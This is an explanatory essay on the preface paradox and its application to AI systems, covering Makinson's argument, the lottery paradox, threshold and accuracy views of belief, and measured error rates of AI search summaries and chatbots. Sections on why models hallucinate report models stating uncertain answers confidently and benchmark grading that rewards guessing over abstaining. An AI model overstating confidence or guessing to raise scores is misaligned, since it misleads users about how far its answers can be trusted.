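# The preface paradox for AI systems that make vast numbers of assertions

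## What is the preface paradox?

The preface paradox is a puzzle about rational belief. Someone who writes a careful book has good reason to believe each sentence in it. But since even careful books usually contain errors, the writer also has good reason to believe that some sentence in it is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, and philosophers have commonly held that nobody can rationally keep beliefs they know to be inconsistent. Yet the writer seems to have made no mistake in reasoning. An AI system that answers questions for millions of people is in a similar position. Each of its answers may be well supported, but some of them are almost certainly wrong.

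The logician David Makinson named the preface paradox and gave it its standard form in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). As a graduate student, he had noticed an odd sentence in the preface to Raymond Wilder's textbook *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics*. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein are not their fault". Most authors write that any remaining errors are their own, which leaves open whether there are any, but Wilder's sentence implies that there are some. The 1982 reprint has three pages of errata, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

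### Makinson's argument

The author believes each of the assertions s1, s2, ..., sn in the body of the book. But readers and reviewers have corrected sentences in the author's earlier books, which the author also believed when those books went to press. On this evidence, the new book very likely contains errors that nobody has found yet. The author therefore comes to believe the preface statement, which is that at least one of the book's assertions is false. Its logical form is not-(s1 and s2 and ... and sn).

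The author now has n+1 beliefs, and they cannot all be true, because if s1 to sn are all true, the preface statement is false. Elementary logic is enough to show this, so the author cannot claim to be unaware of the conflict. The argument does not rely on numerical estimates. The author has learned from experience in the ordinary way, and Makinson calls the author "rational though inconsistent".

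The preface statement is stronger than an admission of fallibility, because it asserts that the book contains an error, without saying where. An author who could be wrong about every sentence might still be wrong about none. Makinson contrasts his puzzle with an earlier one by A. M. MacIver, about people who believe that there is a train at 10.15 but add that they could be wrong. MacIver's puzzle depends on words like "could" and "may", which the preface statement doesn't contain.

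Makinson was not satisfied with simply declaring the author irrational or declaring inconsistency harmless. He tentatively suggested that people use "rational" both for a single belief and for a whole set of beliefs, as when they assess someone's "position" on a subject. Calling a position rational means more than that each belief in it is rational. On this account, the example shows that each of the n+1 beliefs is rational, which may be surprising but is not a paradox. The paradox arises when someone takes this as proof that the set is rational.

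Makinson acknowledged in the last lines of the note that if each belief is rational and the set is not, then an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them. He called this implication "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome". It is unwelcome because the author ought to change something, but the evidence does not favour any particular change. The corrections to earlier books do not single out any sentence in this one, each sentence seems right when the author examines it alone, and dropping the preface statement would mean ignoring a track record. The problem also affects people who are not authors. Makinson's other example is a philosopher who expects some of their present views to turn out wrong, and anyone with many opinions and a little modesty is in the same position. Nearly half a century later, Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*,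 was more willing to let such people keep their inconsistent beliefs, under conditions best discussed with the later solutions.

### The principles that clash

The preface paradox arises from three principles, each attractive by itself. The first is that it is rational to believe a claim when the evidence for it is strong enough. Philosophers often put this in terms of credence, a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The threshold view of belief then says that it is rational to believe a claim when one's rational credence in it reaches some threshold below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* discusses this view under its usual name, the Lockean thesis. The second principle, the conjunction rule, is that anyone who rationally believes several claims may rationally believe that all of them are true. The third,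 consistency, is that rational beliefs do not contradict one another.

A leaflet with three claims is enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose it says that the town bridge opened in 1889 (A), that it has fourteen arches (B) and that its engineer was born in Leeds (C). Let the threshold for belief be two thirds, and let the writer's credence in each claim be 0.68. Assume also that the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the writer's credence in the others. The probability that all three are true is then 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.31, and the probability that at least one is false is about 0.69. The contradiction follows in four steps.

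1. The writer's credence in A, in B and in C is above the threshold, so it is rational to believe each.
2. The writer's credence in "at least one of A, B and C is false" is also above the threshold, so it is rational to believe that too.
3. By the conjunction rule, applied to step 1, it is rational to believe "A and B and C".
4. By the conjunction rule again, applied to steps 2 and 3, it is rational to believe that all three claims are true and that at least one is false.

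Step 4 violates the consistency requirement. The writer reaches it by applying the conjunction rule twice. The first application combines claims with a probability of 0.68 into a claim with a probability of 0.31, which the threshold view alone would not accept. The second produces a claim that has no chance of being true.

Giving up the conjunction rule stops the argument after step 2, so the author never comes to believe an outright contradiction. But the author still has four beliefs that cannot all be true. This is allowed by a weak form of consistency, which forbids believing any single contradiction, but not by a strong form, which forbids any set of beliefs that cannot all be true together. Makinson's argument bears directly on the strong form and does not need the conjunction rule. Some later writers therefore accept inconsistent sets of beliefs, while others deny that the author was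 entitled to one of the beliefs.

Two thirds is a low threshold for belief, and with three independent claims the example fails at any threshold much above it. At a threshold of 0.95, it takes 59 independent claims, each held with a credence of 0.95, before the preface statement reaches the threshold too. At 0.99, it takes 459. Intuition also seems to depend on the number of claims. Martin Smith (2020), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, imagines a guest at a drinks reception who blurts out three facts about primates to an eminent primatologist. She replies that something he just said is wrong, but someone whisks her away before she can explain. Smith says it would be irrational for the guest to go on believing all three. Hardly anyone reacts that way to an author with a thousand well-checked sentences and a modest preface. Looking back in 2012, Makinson wrote, "Size matters". Some arithmetic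 supports the intuition. If exactly one of three equally doubtful claims is false, the credence in each can be no more than two thirds, whereas it can stay at 0.999999 if exactly one of a million is false.

The paradox does not arise for someone who has only credences. In a 1929 manuscript, which Makinson's later paper quotes, Frank Ramsey observed that nobody can assert p, q and r and also that one of them is false without self-contradiction, but that a person can be nearly certain of each and nearly certain that one is false. The leaflet writer's credences of 0.68 in each claim and 0.69 in the preface statement are consistent. The paradox returns when people believe or assert things outright, and most statements in books are outright assertions.

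A norm of assertion is a rule about what a speaker needs in order to assert something, such as knowing it, having good reason for it, or its being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* attributes to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus the idea that a speaker who asserts something claims to know it, and contrasts this with the weaker idea that assertion aims only at truth. If a speaker needs only good reasons, every sentence in the author's book may be acceptable, including the preface. If a speaker needs knowledge or truth, the author has broken the rule at least once, because at least one of the n+1 assertions is false and nobody can know a falsehood.

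### The lottery paradox

The preface paradox resembles the slightly older lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Take a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, and if any probability short of certainty is enough for belief, that one should be. The same goes for every other ticket. By the conjunction rule, it is then rational to believe that no ticket will win, although one is certain to. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below certainty, a large enough lottery brings the problem back. Kyburg concluded that the conjunction rule should be rejected, and jokingly called the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis". The two paradoxes have the same logical structure, but one ticket must win, whereas a book might be free of error, however unlikely that is. The evidence also differs.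 The size of the lottery is the only evidence that any given ticket will lose, and it is the same for every ticket, while the sentences of a book rest on separate evidence and some have much better support than others. This changes where a critic can object. Smith observes that the doubtful step in the lottery is believing that a given ticket has lost, since the odds alone may justify only the belief that it has very probably lost. In the preface paradox, the doubtful step is the preface statement, which rests on the general record of authors and not on anything found in this book.

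### When the author is an AI system

Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but the puzzle arises either way. A system that answers questions produces assertions, or something that its users treat as assertions, and each has some probability of being true. We can ask whether the system should have given each answer, considered separately, and whether it makes sense to give all of them alongside the preface statement. This case differs from that of the book in four ways.

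The most obvious difference is that people can measure an AI system's errors. Makinson's author infers from old corrections that there are probably new mistakes. Testers can ask an AI system thousands of questions with known answers and calculate its error rate, the share of answers in a stated set that are false. The start-up Oumi did this for the New York Times with the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, using 4,326 searches from a standard factual benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85 per cent of the time under the model Gemini 2 and 91 per cent after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The 9 per cent error rate applies to the benchmark questions and may not hold for what people actually type into Google. But Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search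 Engine Land's account of the same analysis, *Google AI Overviews*, and at anything like that volume the preface statement is much more than a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds theoretical support by deriving a lower limit on the rate at which a language model generates errors, which is roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, fails to tell valid responses from erroneous ones.

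Google's notice under these summaries reads "AI responses may include mistakes", which is the kind of remark that interested MacIver. The test results support Makinson's stronger claim that some of the responses are mistaken.

Judging whether a system can tell its good answers from its bad ones requires knowing its calibration as well as its error rate. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent of them are right. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time but claims 99 per cent confidence makes few errors and is still poorly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated system faces the preface problem. If it gives a thousand answers at 90 per cent confidence, it should expect about a hundred to be false, and it can work this out from its own confidence without corrections from readers.

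The answers also go to different people. A book's readers can compare its chapters, and a reader who accepts everything in it has in effect accepted the conjunction. Nobody receives the whole output of a search engine or a chatbot. A user might see one answer, or a few hundred over a year, and has little use for the claim that all the answers the system ever gave are true. The conjunction rule therefore matters somewhat less, at least to the user. Spreading the answers across many people also removes a safeguard, because the reviewers who wrote to Makinson's author had the whole book. The company that runs the system is better placed to examine the answers together. However, a user who bases a long piece of work on many answers does conjoin them.

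Finally, a system may give contradictory answers to the same question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions, putting each question in several wordings with the same meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed only a little between wordings, but the models switched between a right and a wrong answer on many individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 per cent. Answers can also vary when the wording is identical. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran each of 270 prompts ten times on five models and counted between 89.6 and 97.4 per cent of the prompts as consistently answered, depending on the model. Some of the varying answers differed only in detail, but others contradicted each other. Asked whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, makes a site safe, Claude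 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption, yet both answers scored 9 or above for quality.

The assertions in Makinson's book, s1 to sn, could all have been true, and only the preface made the set inconsistent. When a system has told one person that HTTPS gives two guarantees and another that it gives only one, its answers are inconsistent even without a preface, and it follows by logic alone that at least one of them is false. Because the conflict is between two answers rather than across a whole book, the number of assertions can't excuse it. But neither user can see the conflict, since each has seen only one of the answers.

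## How sure can an AI system be that some of its answers are false?

If 50 independent claims each have a credence of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The preface statement, that at least one is false, therefore has a probability of about 0.395. With 69 claims, it becomes more likely than not. With a million such claims, the expected number of errors is 10,000, and the probability that every claim is true has more than four thousand zeros after the decimal point. Even if each of a million independent answers has only a one-in-a-million chance of being false, the expected number of errors is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

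The probabilities of "at least one error" assume that the answers are independent. The expected number of errors does not depend on this assumption, because it is the sum of each answer's probability of being false. Suppose a million answers all depended on one fact, so that they were either all true or all false, with a 1 per cent chance of being false. The expected number of errors would still be 10,000, but the preface statement would have a probability of only 1 per cent. Errors can also exclude one another. If at most one of the 50 claims can be false, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the probability of an error rises from 39.5 to 50 per cent.

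Answers from one AI model share causes of error, since one misleading web page or one gap in the training data can make many of them false. But the errors would have to be extremely correlated to cast doubt on the preface statement. If the million answers fell into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, with the answers in each block either all true or all false, the chance of at least one error would still be above 99.99 per cent.

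A single known error makes the preface statement certain for all the answers a system has already given. When a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, its AI Overview, a generated summary, replied that there were no credible reports of his death. A newspaper article about the death appeared directly beneath it, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article on Oumi's test. Probability matters for sets in which nobody has found an error yet, such as next week's answers.

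### Oumi's test and the hourly count

Oumi's figures of 85 and 91 per cent come from tests in October 2025 and February 2026 that used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, shows that the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Webb's chart for the newer model covers 1,609 queries, because Oumi analysed only overviews whose cited passages it could retrieve. Only 158 queries allowed a like-for-like comparison of the two models, and on those the share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 per cent. "Correct" also refers only to the fact that the question asked for, so an overview could give the right date, add something false about the event, and still count as correct.

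Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The benchmark does contain mistakes, but OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates that only about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty. Even if every faulty question had counted against Google, about 6 per cent of the overviews would still have been wrong. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, but Webb points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 per cent of each other. Critics also objected that an AI model had graded the answers. Oumi's staff checked the AI grading by hand, but only on small samples, one of 25 overviews. Google's own tests hardly contradict the result. In them, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 per cent of the time when it worked without a search engine, and Google says that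 AI Overviews do better because they search first.

The New York Times combined the 9 per cent error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 per cent of that is 51 million. TechSpot's figure of more than 57 million corresponds to an error rate of one in ten. Both figures assume that every search produces an AI overview, and most searches may not. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 per cent of them. At that rate, Google would show 78 million overviews an hour, of which 7 million would be wrong. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, estimates up to 225 billion false summaries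 a year, which matches a 9 per cent error rate if half of all searches produce an overview.

The table shows how the number of wrong overviews per hour depends on the two assumptions. The error rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent are hypothetical.

| Searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong at 9% | Wrong at 1% | Wrong at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 571 million | 51 million | 5.7 million | 571,000 |
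| Half | 285 million | 26 million | 2.9 million | 285,000 |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million | 782,000 | 78,000 |

The largest and smallest figures differ by a factor of more than 600. This matters a great deal when estimating how much harm the errors do, but the preface statement is practically certain even in the bottom right-hand corner.

Google's second complaint is the stronger one, because neither the 9 per cent nor the 13.7 per cent comes from a sample of ordinary use. OpenAI accepted most SimpleQA questions only if GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 had given a false answer to them, so the benchmark is harder than everyday searching. The Decoder adds that it is meant for models without internet access. But each question also needed one indisputable answer that would not change over time, which excludes vague, disputed and fast-moving subjects where errors may be common and harder to count.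 The trending queries are also unrepresentative, since just over half were about sport and only 278 were about health. Fewer than 8 per cent were phrased as questions, and Google showed an overview for 64.7 per cent of those, against 9.5 per cent of the rest. People who type whole questions therefore see many more overviews than the average suggests.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

Xu and colleagues also used a language model to break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each claim with the pages that its overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4 per cent. Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, so the comparison seems reliable.

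The 11.0 per cent is the share of claims that the cited pages did not support, which is different from an error rate. One overview claimed that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket-selling site. None of its cited pages mentioned AXS, but the claim could well be true. Another said that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, which looks like a plain error because a cited page explained that it would only loop around it. Some failures came from the method. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and if those pages did support every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather was a worse problem because Google takes live temperatures and forecasts from a data feed, and the numbers on the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it. More than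 half of the claims in the climate category therefore failed the check, although Google may have reported the weather correctly.

A supported claim can also be false, because its source may be wrong. Google dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, and one of its sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. True answers also often lack support. In Webb's chart of 1,609 queries, 52 per cent of the overviews gave the correct answer along with at least one claim that the cited passages did not support.

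On medical questions, how well an answer's citations support it may have little to do with how accurate it is. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4 per cent of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the cited statements. Graded against criteria written by physicians, the overviews earned 54.2 per cent of the available points for accuracy, and the better-supported overviews were no more accurate than the others. An overview can lose points by leaving out a caveat, so the accuracy score is not an error rate either. It is more telling that, on questions for which the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 per cent of the overviews contained such a claim. Xu and colleagues had found health to be the best-supported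 of their categories, at 94.8 per cent, but from only 74 overviews. The later study found far lower support, using longer and more difficult questions and a stricter checker.

The audit of trending queries also gives rough evidence of how failures cluster. The average overview contained 13 claims. If every overview had exactly 13 and unsupported claims occurred independently, only about 22 per cent of overviews would be fully supported. The actual share was 41.9 per cent, while 64 overviews had no supported claims. Differences in length explain some of the gap, but unsupported claims also seem to cluster. If false claims cluster in the same way, more overviews are free of error than independence would predict, and those with errors contain more of them on average.

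### Error rates in newer models

The 9 per cent figure is for February 2026 and may be too high now, because The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate on one independent index fell by 38 percentage points between Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible falsehood that a language model produces, though some testers, including Oumi, use it for any unsupported claim.

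Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety and performance, with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce errors, and it warns against treating the results as error rates for ordinary use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

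In an older test that comes closer to everyday use, OpenAI ran GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, about 0.8 per cent of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. The preface problem thus arises even within a single response. If each claim has a 0.8 per cent chance of being false, a response with seven or eight independent claims has about a 5.8 per cent chance of containing an error.

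Error rates are much higher on tests that look for the limits of a model's knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly in April 2026, the highest score recorded at that time. Live in the Future reports that when the model did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten instead of declining to answer. More than a third of all its responses were therefore false. Error rates for models from the same company thus range from under 1 per cent to over 35 per cent, depending on what the tester asks and whether the count is of claims or of whole answers, but none of these tests gives a rate anywhere near one in a million.

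Tests of this size could not show such a rate either. If a system answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions correctly, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true error rate of 0.07 per cent, or about 700 errors per million answers.

### Why language models produce errors

Current error rates might be temporary, in which case the preface statement would eventually stop being true of AI systems. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first made a statistical argument that gives a reason to expect errors from the basic training method, though not from every system that uses it.

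The argument concerns a "base model", which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. It applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a general rule. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it. By a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about 20 per cent of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will give birthdays that are not in the training text. A model that matches the statistics of real text must therefore produce unseen birthdays in about 20 per cent of its birthday statements. But it has no information about which of them are true, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person. Nearly all the unseen birthdays it produces will be false, so its error rate on birthdays will be about 20 per cent even if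 the training text contains no mistakes.

With two colleagues, Kalai and Vempala extended the argument to other kinds of error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their starting point is that a model able to produce only valid responses could also be used to tell valid responses from invalid ones. The exact lower limit is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses and E the number of plausible but wrong ones. For birthdays V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, taken over the responses to which the model gives a relatively high probability. Ordinary training keeps δ small. If the training text gives no clue to a fact, sorting true statements from false ones is little better than tossing a coin, the misclassification rate is close to one half, and the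 lower limit on errors approaches 100 per cent.

This does not prove that every AI system must make errors, and Kalai and Vempala reject that reading. Their argument gives no reason to expect errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training text. A system can also look things up, as AI Overviews do, and, most importantly, it can abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that never errs because it uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the formula because the program's δ is large when it no longer imitates the text it learned from.

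One explanation for the errors that remain after further training is the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it scores best if it always guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini attempts almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy score is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

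They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cares about accuracy scores has a reason not to adopt the remedy. They propose telling a model the penalty for errors along with each question, which sets how confident it must be before answering. Developers do not always make newer models more cautious. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

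A system can therefore choose to avoid some errors, but it has to be extraordinarily cautious to make the preface statement unlikely to be true. Over a million independent answers, at least one error is more likely than not unless the error rate is below about 0.7 in a million. The program with the fixed list could achieve that rate, but a system that answers whatever people ask probably can't.

### Who knows the error rate?

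Makinson's author knows both what the book says and how earlier books fared. For an AI system, this knowledge is split between the developer and the model. The developer has test results and knows roughly how many questions the system answers. During a conversation, the model usually has no record of its answers to other people. It can have some indication of how reliable its current answer is, but it can get its overall error rate only from its training data, its instructions or a search.

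The reliability of that indication depends on how one asks for it. In 2024, OpenAI asked several of its models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. OpenAI then asked the models each question 100 times. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of them, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct, so a tester could learn more from repeating the question than from the model's stated confidence. In the 2026 experiment with pairs of answers, disagreement between two attempts was likewise a useful sign of error.

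Further training can make calibration worse. Kalai and his co-authors reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the responses they prefer. More recent models can still sound surer than they are. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Opus 5 was unsure of an answer but stated it confidently.

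Poor calibration hardly affects the preface statement, that some of the model's answers are false. A model that is 99.9 per cent confident in each of a million answers would expect about 1,000 errors. If only 91 per cent of the answers are right, there are about 90,000. The model has greatly underestimated the number of errors, but it is still right that some exist. Poor calibration is a bigger problem for the other half of the paradox, the claim that each answer is justified.

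### Is each answer justified?

The preface paradox requires that a speaker have good reason for every assertion, and an error rate of 9 per cent makes it doubtful that an AI system does. If all anyone knows about an answer is that it comes from a system that is right 91 per cent of the time, the rational credence in it is 0.91. On the threshold view of belief, that credence is high enough for rational belief if the threshold is 0.9 but not if it is 0.95.

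Two very different systems can also have the same average error rate of about 9 per cent. One might have a 9 per cent chance of error on every question. Another might have a 0.1 per cent chance on nine questions out of ten and an 89 per cent chance on the tenth. In the second system, nearly all the errors are answers it should not have given, so they pose no puzzle about rational belief. Some of the mistakes in Oumi's test look like this. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview said that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own website, which listed him.

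But removing the worst answers does not remove the paradox. Suppose the second system answers a million questions and its developer makes it abstain on the worst tenth. The remaining 900,000 answers each have a credence of 0.999, so each is better supported than most sentences in most books. About 900 of them are still false, and neither the system nor its developer can tell which.

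## Can it be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true?

A developer who believes each of those 900,000 answers and believes some of them are false has beliefs that cannot all be true. Several philosophers see nothing wrong with this. They think Makinson's author is rational and reject the conjunction rule, which leads from believing each sentence to believing that the whole book is free of error.

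Kyburg had reached this conclusion about the lottery before Makinson wrote about prefaces. One way to save the conjunction rule is to require certainty for belief, so that nobody should believe that ticket 1 will lose. According to Makinson, Kyburg replied in 1963 that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Richard Foley, who gave the Lockean thesis its name, applied it to both paradoxes, and *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) followed his approach. As the leaflet about the bridge showed, we should expect the conjunction rule to fail on the threshold view.

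Talbott's (2005) review of David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* retells Christensen's best-known example. Professor X, a historian, believes every statement in his new book. He also believes that every earlier book in his field, his own included, contained several errors, and that his colleagues Y and Z check details more carefully than he does. He expects reviewers to find mistakes in their new books too. Under the conjunction rule, X is nevertheless entitled to believe that his new book has none. Christensen then adds a Society for Historical Exactitude, which offers a large cash prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. By the same rule, X should expect to win, and should turn down a good deal on a used car because he will soon be able to afford the car of his dreams.

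The example shows only that X should not believe that his book is free of error. Someone who wants to keep the conjunction rule can accept this and conclude that X should give up one of his other beliefs. Christensen's diagnosis is attractive because none of those other beliefs looks mistaken.

The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different attitudes by "belief", as Littlejohn (2024) points out. Littlejohn defends the modest claim that, on at least one important notion of belief, a thinker can rationally hold beliefs while knowing that together they entail a contradiction. It is hard to deny that this can be rational if believing something is just being confident enough of it, but it is much less obvious if believing something means treating it as settled.

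### How large an inconsistent set has to be

On the threshold view, rejecting the conjunction rule does not make every inconsistency rational, because there is a minimum size for a set of rational beliefs that cannot all be true.

1. Whatever the facts are, at most k − 1 of the claims are true.
2. The expected number of true claims is therefore at most k − 1.
3. The expected number of true claims equals the sum of their probabilities, so that sum is at most k − 1.
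4. If every claim has a probability above the threshold t, the sum is greater than k × t. So k × t must be less than k − 1, and t must be less than (k − 1)/k.

For two claims, the limit is one half. Any sensible threshold is at least that high, since a lower one would let people believe a claim and its negation on the same evidence. The threshold view therefore rules out believing two contradictory claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who believes that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and also that she wrote fewer than four. For four claims, such as the three in the bridge leaflet plus the preface statement, the limit is three quarters.

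If 20 claims cannot all be true, they cannot all have a probability above 0.95. A lottery with 20 tickets and one prize reaches this limit exactly, because each ticket has a 95 per cent chance of losing. Someone whose threshold for belief is a probability of 0.94 can believe of every ticket that it will lose, but someone whose threshold is 0.96 cannot believe it of any. For a million claims the limit is 0.999999, which is above almost any threshold anyone would propose. A threshold of 0.99 rules out every inconsistent set of fewer than 100 beliefs, but only a threshold of complete certainty rules out all inconsistent sets.

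These limits describe the most favourable case, in which no two claims can be false together. Nineteen claims at 0.95 are then enough to give the preface statement a probability of 0.95, because their 5 per cent risks of error add up to 95 per cent without overlapping. If the claims are independent, it takes 59 claims for the preface statement to reach 0.95, which makes 60 beliefs in all.

Makinson's later conditions for accepting a known inconsistency fit this result well. The first requires the smallest inconsistent subset of the beliefs to be large. Two answers that contradict each other, like the pair about HTTPS, fail this condition, and at least one of them should have a credence of at most one half.

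The second condition is that removing the inconsistency would require too much work or too great a loss. The author can drop the preface statement, cut sentences until no serious danger of error remains, which leaves a very slim book, or keep rechecking everything. Makinson recommends checking for as long as the burden is bearable. Each round takes time and turns up fewer mistakes than the last, so at some point the author may reasonably stop. That point depends on how much time and effort checking takes, so a developer who can have software recheck a million answers overnight has less excuse for stopping early than an author with a shelf of sources.

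### The accuracy argument

The threshold has so far been an assumption, but Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, derives it from the idea that people want to believe what is true and not what is false. Dr. Truthlove has written a book with a modest preface. She notices that at least one of her beliefs is certain to be false, which she hates, and at least one is certain to be true, which she loves. Whether she should be content depends on how much she cares about believing truths compared with avoiding falsehoods.

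Suppose that each true belief earns a reward R, each false belief costs a penalty W, and having no belief about a claim scores zero. The score for a whole set of beliefs is the sum of the scores for its members. If someone's credence in a claim is p, the expected score for believing it is

R × p − W × (1 − p)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 9/10. A larger penalty raises the threshold, but any finite penalty leaves it below 1, so anyone who considers error only finitely bad should believe some things without being certain of them.

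Because the scores add up, each claim can be judged separately, and the set with the highest expected score consists of the claims whose credence is above the threshold. These claims are sometimes inconsistent, because each is chosen without checking it against the others.

An archivist has three letters and knows that exactly one is a forgery, but not which one. The archivist's credence that any given letter is genuine is therefore two thirds. If R is 1 and W is 1.5, the threshold for belief is 0.6, so the archivist should believe that letter 1 is genuine, that letter 2 is genuine, that letter 3 is genuine, and that one of them is a forgery. The table compares these four beliefs with three consistent alternatives.

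| Beliefs | Score if letter 1 is the forgery | If letter 2 is | If letter 3 is | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each letter is genuine; one is a forgery | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One is a forgery (nothing else) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Letters 1 and 2 are genuine; one is a forgery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Letters 1 and 2 are genuine; one is a forgery; it is letter 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.67 |

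The inconsistent set has the highest expected score. It also beats the cautious set (second row) wherever the forgery is, so an archivist who cares only about accuracy as scored here has no reason to prefer caution. But if the penalty W were 3 instead of 1.5, the threshold would be 0.75, the inconsistent set would score 0 in every case, and the cautious set would win.

The same calculation applies to a book. Suppose it has a thousand independent sentences, each with a credence of 0.99, and that R is 1 and W is 9. Each sentence has an expected score of 0.9, so the book's is 900. The preface statement, with a credence above 0.9999, adds almost one more point. The author could restore consistency by dropping the preface statement and losing that point. Dropping one sentence instead would lower the expected score by 0.9, but the remaining beliefs would then imply that the dropped sentence was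 the false one, and the author has no evidence for that.

Easwaran wants to show that such beliefs are coherent, in the sense that no other set scores at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Any set that did would have a higher expected score on all probabilities that give every case some chance. So a set with the highest expected score on some such probabilities is coherent. Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argue more fully for this sort of view in joint work. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, also derives the Lockean thesis from the aim of accuracy, and allows the threshold to vary with the claim and the context.

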